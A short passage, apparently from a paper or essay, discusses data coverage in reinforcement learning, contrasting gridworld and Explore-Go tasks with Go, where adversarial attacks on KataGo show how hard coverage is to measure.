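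In most of the gridworld tasks and most of the tests of Explore-Go, the agent has to reach a particular place. It can usually recover from a wrong turn, and it has no opponent. Santos and colleagues assume an adversary when they argue for spreading data evenly. That adversary was unrealistic in a corridor, but a Go opponent who has found a weakness comes much closer to it. A low average error over KataGo's own games would give little protection against such an opponent.

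Coverage is hard to define when an environment has too many states to list. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a program that trained on a trillion different ones would have covered only one part in 10¹⁶⁰, and a thousand times more data would still leave the share close to zero. A useful measure would have to group positions by the features that matter for choosing a move, such as whether a ring of stones is in danger. The attacks on KataGo show how difficult that is, because the network can respond quite differently to rings that look alike to a human.
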